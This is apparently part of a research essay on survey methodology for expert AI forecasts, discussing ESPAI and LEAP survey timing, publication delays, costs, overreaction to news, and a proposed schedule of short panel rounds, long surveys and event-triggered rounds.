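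ESPAI's delays in publishing results have varied widely. Grace posted preliminary results of the 2022 round on 4 August 2022, the day after it closed. The 2023 round closed on 24 October, and AI Impacts published a summary about ten weeks later, on 4 January 2024. A preprint followed the next day, and the journal version came out in October 2025. The answers from December 2024 were published in September 2026, 21 months later. By then, the newest previously published ESPAI answers were almost three years old.

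That delay affected what policymakers read. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues gave 2047 as the HLMI date from the most recent large survey of experts, more than a year after AI Impacts had collected the answers that put it at 2042. The 2042 date may also have been out of date by September 2026. If the date had kept moving at its 2023–2024 pace, it would have shifted another seven or eight years earlier during the delay, but nobody knows whether it did.

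A team could publish a one-page table of its main results within a month and the full paper later, after careful analysis. The early results can be close to the final ones. In the 2022 round, the HLMI date in the preliminary post was only one year off the date in the later paper. The team should choose the contents of the table before it sees the answers, because otherwise it will tend to release the most surprising results first.

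### A forecast nearly reached while the survey was open

While LEAP's eighth wave was open in spring 2026, METR's record for the longest software tasks that AI systems complete with 80% success rose from 1.5 hours to 3.1. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and 84% of that increase happened in 18 days. The new record was also above the public's median forecast of 3 hours and close to the superforecasters' 3.5.

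The forecasts were not absurd. The median expert's answer implied that the record would double about every seven months. But the record rises in jumps, when METR tests a better model, and a single jump made up most of the progress expected for the year. More than seven months were left, and the record could still rise in that time but could not fall.

Published descriptions of current AI went out of date just as quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) described AI as able to finish 30-minute software tasks with 80% success.

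More frequent waves would not have prevented this, because LEAP's were already about a month apart. A shorter response window would help a little. ESPAI's 2022 round stayed open for more than seven weeks and its 2023 round for 20 days, so there was much less time for news to break during the 2023 round.

It would help more to ask panelists for the probability that the record will pass 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours by the end of the year, instead of asking for one number. If the record then jumped to three hours, all four questions would still be open, and readers could see how likely panelists had thought a much larger jump was.

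The experts' longer-term forecast, an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, may also go out of date early. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours would take only about one and a quarter doublings in more than three years, a much slower pace than the same group expected for 2026. A median can combine answers from people who reasoned very differently, so some experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown while others may not have compared their two answers.

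### Yearly, half-yearly, monthly or after an event

The costs below are for rounds as large as ESPAI's in 2023, when AI Impacts paid respondents about $100,000 in total. They exclude staff time, some of which was spent sending the payments through many countries' banking systems.

| Schedule | Payments per year | Time per year for someone who answers every round | Main weakness | Most useful for |
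|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | $100,000 | 16 minutes | Misses changes that reverse within the year | Following a trend |
| Half-yearly | $200,000 | 32 minutes | Needs a large sample or a panel | Following a trend when opinion is moving quickly |
| Monthly | $1.2 million | over 3 hours | Reports noise and reactions to headlines | Finding out when opinion changed |
| After an event | $100,000 per round | Unpredictable | Catches opinion when it is most excited | Measuring the immediate effect of that event |

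ESPAI's response rate fell from 17% in 2022 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Researchers may be growing tired of yearly invitations, but the decline could also have other causes. AI Impacts changed its list of venues in 2023, and other teams are writing to the same people. AI Impacts notes that O'Donovan and colleagues recruited AI researchers in a similar way for a survey published in 2025, and only 4% responded. AI Impacts could test for fatigue by leaving a random tenth of its list out of one round. If those people then reply more often in the next round than everyone else, the yearly invitations are tiring researchers.

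People may overreact to striking news, changing their forecasts too much and then drifting back. Suppose the typical researcher's HLMI date is 2045 in March, 2039 in the week after an impressive new model comes out in April, and 2043 by July. Surveys in March and that week in April would show a six-year shift, but only two years of it would remain by July.

Economists can check whether forecasters overreact to news because they soon learn whether a forecast was right. If forecasters who raise their predictions usually end up too high, they were overreacting. Bordalo, Gennaioli, Ma and colleagues tested professional economic forecasts this way in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020). They found that individual forecasters usually overreacted, while the average forecast usually moved too little. Both can happen at once because forecasters hear different news at different times.

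Nobody can calculate errors for HLMI forecasts yet, but a team could check whether large changes tend to reverse in the next round. It would have to allow for careless answers, which also produce reversals. Someone who happens to give an unusually early date in one round will probably give a later one in the next. If opinions never change and answers vary only by chance, the correlation between one change and the next is −0.5. Tracking the panel's average reduces the problem, because the random errors mostly cancel.

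Sarma and colleagues argue that yearly assessments will be too slow if AI systems with transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s. They want governments to name observable events that would prompt them to reassess their plans, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research.

A survey could use similar triggers, but it shouldn't rely on them alone. If a team surveys people only after dramatic news, every result will come from a month when people are excited, as in the April model example. The team needs a regular round to compare with, and it should ask the same people again about three months after each triggered round to see how much of the change has lasted. It should also write down the triggers in advance, so that it doesn't decide when to ask based on its own interest in a story.

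Some event-triggered rounds may be unnecessary if the team has already asked what people would conclude from the event. METR (2025) describes a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute in which eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters answered such questions. In one, they estimated the probability that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. If that happens, METR will already have their answers. But people don't always react to news as they predict, and the answers of 18 participants are weak evidence of what the field as a whole would think.

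### Economists' quarterly survey and forecasting platforms

The Survey of Professional Forecasters shows that frequent surveys of experts can work for decades. It began in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run it since 1990. Every quarter, a few dozen forecasters predict growth, inflation, unemployment and other features of the US economy. The bank sends out the questionnaire just after the government publishes its first estimate of the previous quarter's GDP, so all the forecasters start from the same figures. It releases the results within days of the deadline.

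A few dozen people are enough for a quarterly survey of professional forecasters because forecasters agree much more closely about next year's economy than AI researchers do about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). If their growth forecasts had a standard deviation of half a percentage point, two rounds of 40 people could detect a change of about 0.3 points, even without the added precision of asking the same people both times.

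Quarterly rounds also suit economists because they get new official data every quarter, and most of them forecast for a living. To answer, they may only need to copy numbers they already have. Few of ESPAI's respondents have thought much about when HLMI might arrive, so each round of a quarterly survey would get many answers made up on the spot.

AI surveys can still copy the timing and the quick release. LEAP could open a wave just after METR updates its measurements, so all panelists see the same record. A survey team could also limit its most frequent questions to things that people can check soon. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* does this once a year, asking about benchmark scores, AI companies' revenues and public opinion. In its 2025 survey, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI.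 Participants learn how they did before they answer the next survey.

Forecasting platforms let people update their predictions whenever they like. New predictions appear almost immediately, and nobody has to send a questionnaire. Grace and colleagues report that the median date for general AI on Metaculus moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. But anyone can take part, so the median doesn't measure what AI researchers think, and it may change because of new participants or a few enthusiasts who check the site every day. Metaculus also defines general AI differently from ESPAI, so its dates can't replace ESPAI's.

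Forecasting platforms could help a survey team decide when to ask again. Between 2023 and 2025, the Metaculus date moved earlier by about four years per calendar year. ESPAI's HLMI date moved at almost the same speed between October 2023 and December 2024. One match between two rough figures could be luck. If it held up over several rounds, though, a team could use the platform to estimate how fast opinion was moving before its next survey, rather than finding out afterwards that it had chosen the wrong interval.

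### A short survey often and a long one rarely

A single schedule doesn't suit every question, so a team could ask a few questions often and the rest rarely. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, for example, asks about the coming quarters in every round, but about average growth over the next ten years only once a year.

For AI researchers, the schedule might look like this:

| Round | When | Who answers | Questions |
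|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Every six months | A panel of about 410 | Three fixed questions, about four minutes |
| Long | Every two years | A new sample of everyone the team can reach | The same three, plus the full questionnaire |
| Reserve | After a trigger named in advance, and again three months later | The panel | The same three, plus one about the event |

The table of sample sizes above lists 410 for a half-yearly panel. The team could recruit panel members from people who answer the long survey and agree to take part again. Because each new sample answers the same three questions as the panel, the team could check whether dropout or panel conditioning had moved the panel's answers away from those of the field.

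One of the three questions should be ESPAI's HLMI question in its original wording, since its answers have moved the fastest relative to the smallest change a team can detect. Another should be a forecast people can check within a year, such as one of METR's record. The team can leave the extinction question for the long survey, because its answers have moved too slowly to justify asking it every six months.

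The third question could be how fast respondents want AI to progress. In ESPAI's December 2024 round, Portfolio reports, 34% wanted slower progress, 29% the current speed and 34% faster. The share who wanted *much* slower progress had risen from 5% to 9% since 2023. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may have changed a great deal in two years, but the two results can't show this because the surveys asked different questions. Asking the same question every six months could have shown any change.

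This schedule would cost less than repeating the full survey every year. At ESPAI's rate of $50 for 15 minutes, a four-minute survey of 410 people costs about $5,500 in payments. Four short rounds a year, two scheduled and two held in reserve for an event, come to about $22,000. A long survey every two years adds an average of $50,000 a year, for a yearly total of $72,000 instead of $100,000. The team might have to pay more per minute to keep busy people in the panel, but it could more than double the rate for the short rounds and still spend about the same as on a yearly full survey.

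A suitable trigger for the reserve round would be METR's record doubling within a month, as it did in May 2026, or the Metaculus date moving by three years within a month. If neither happens, the team saves the money for the next year.

The team could adjust the schedule as it learns how fast opinion changes, but it should be quicker to shorten the interval than to lengthen it. Two short rounds without a detectable change would be a weak reason to wait longer between rounds. ESPAI's forecast date for HLMI barely changed over six years, then shifted by 13 years in just over a year.
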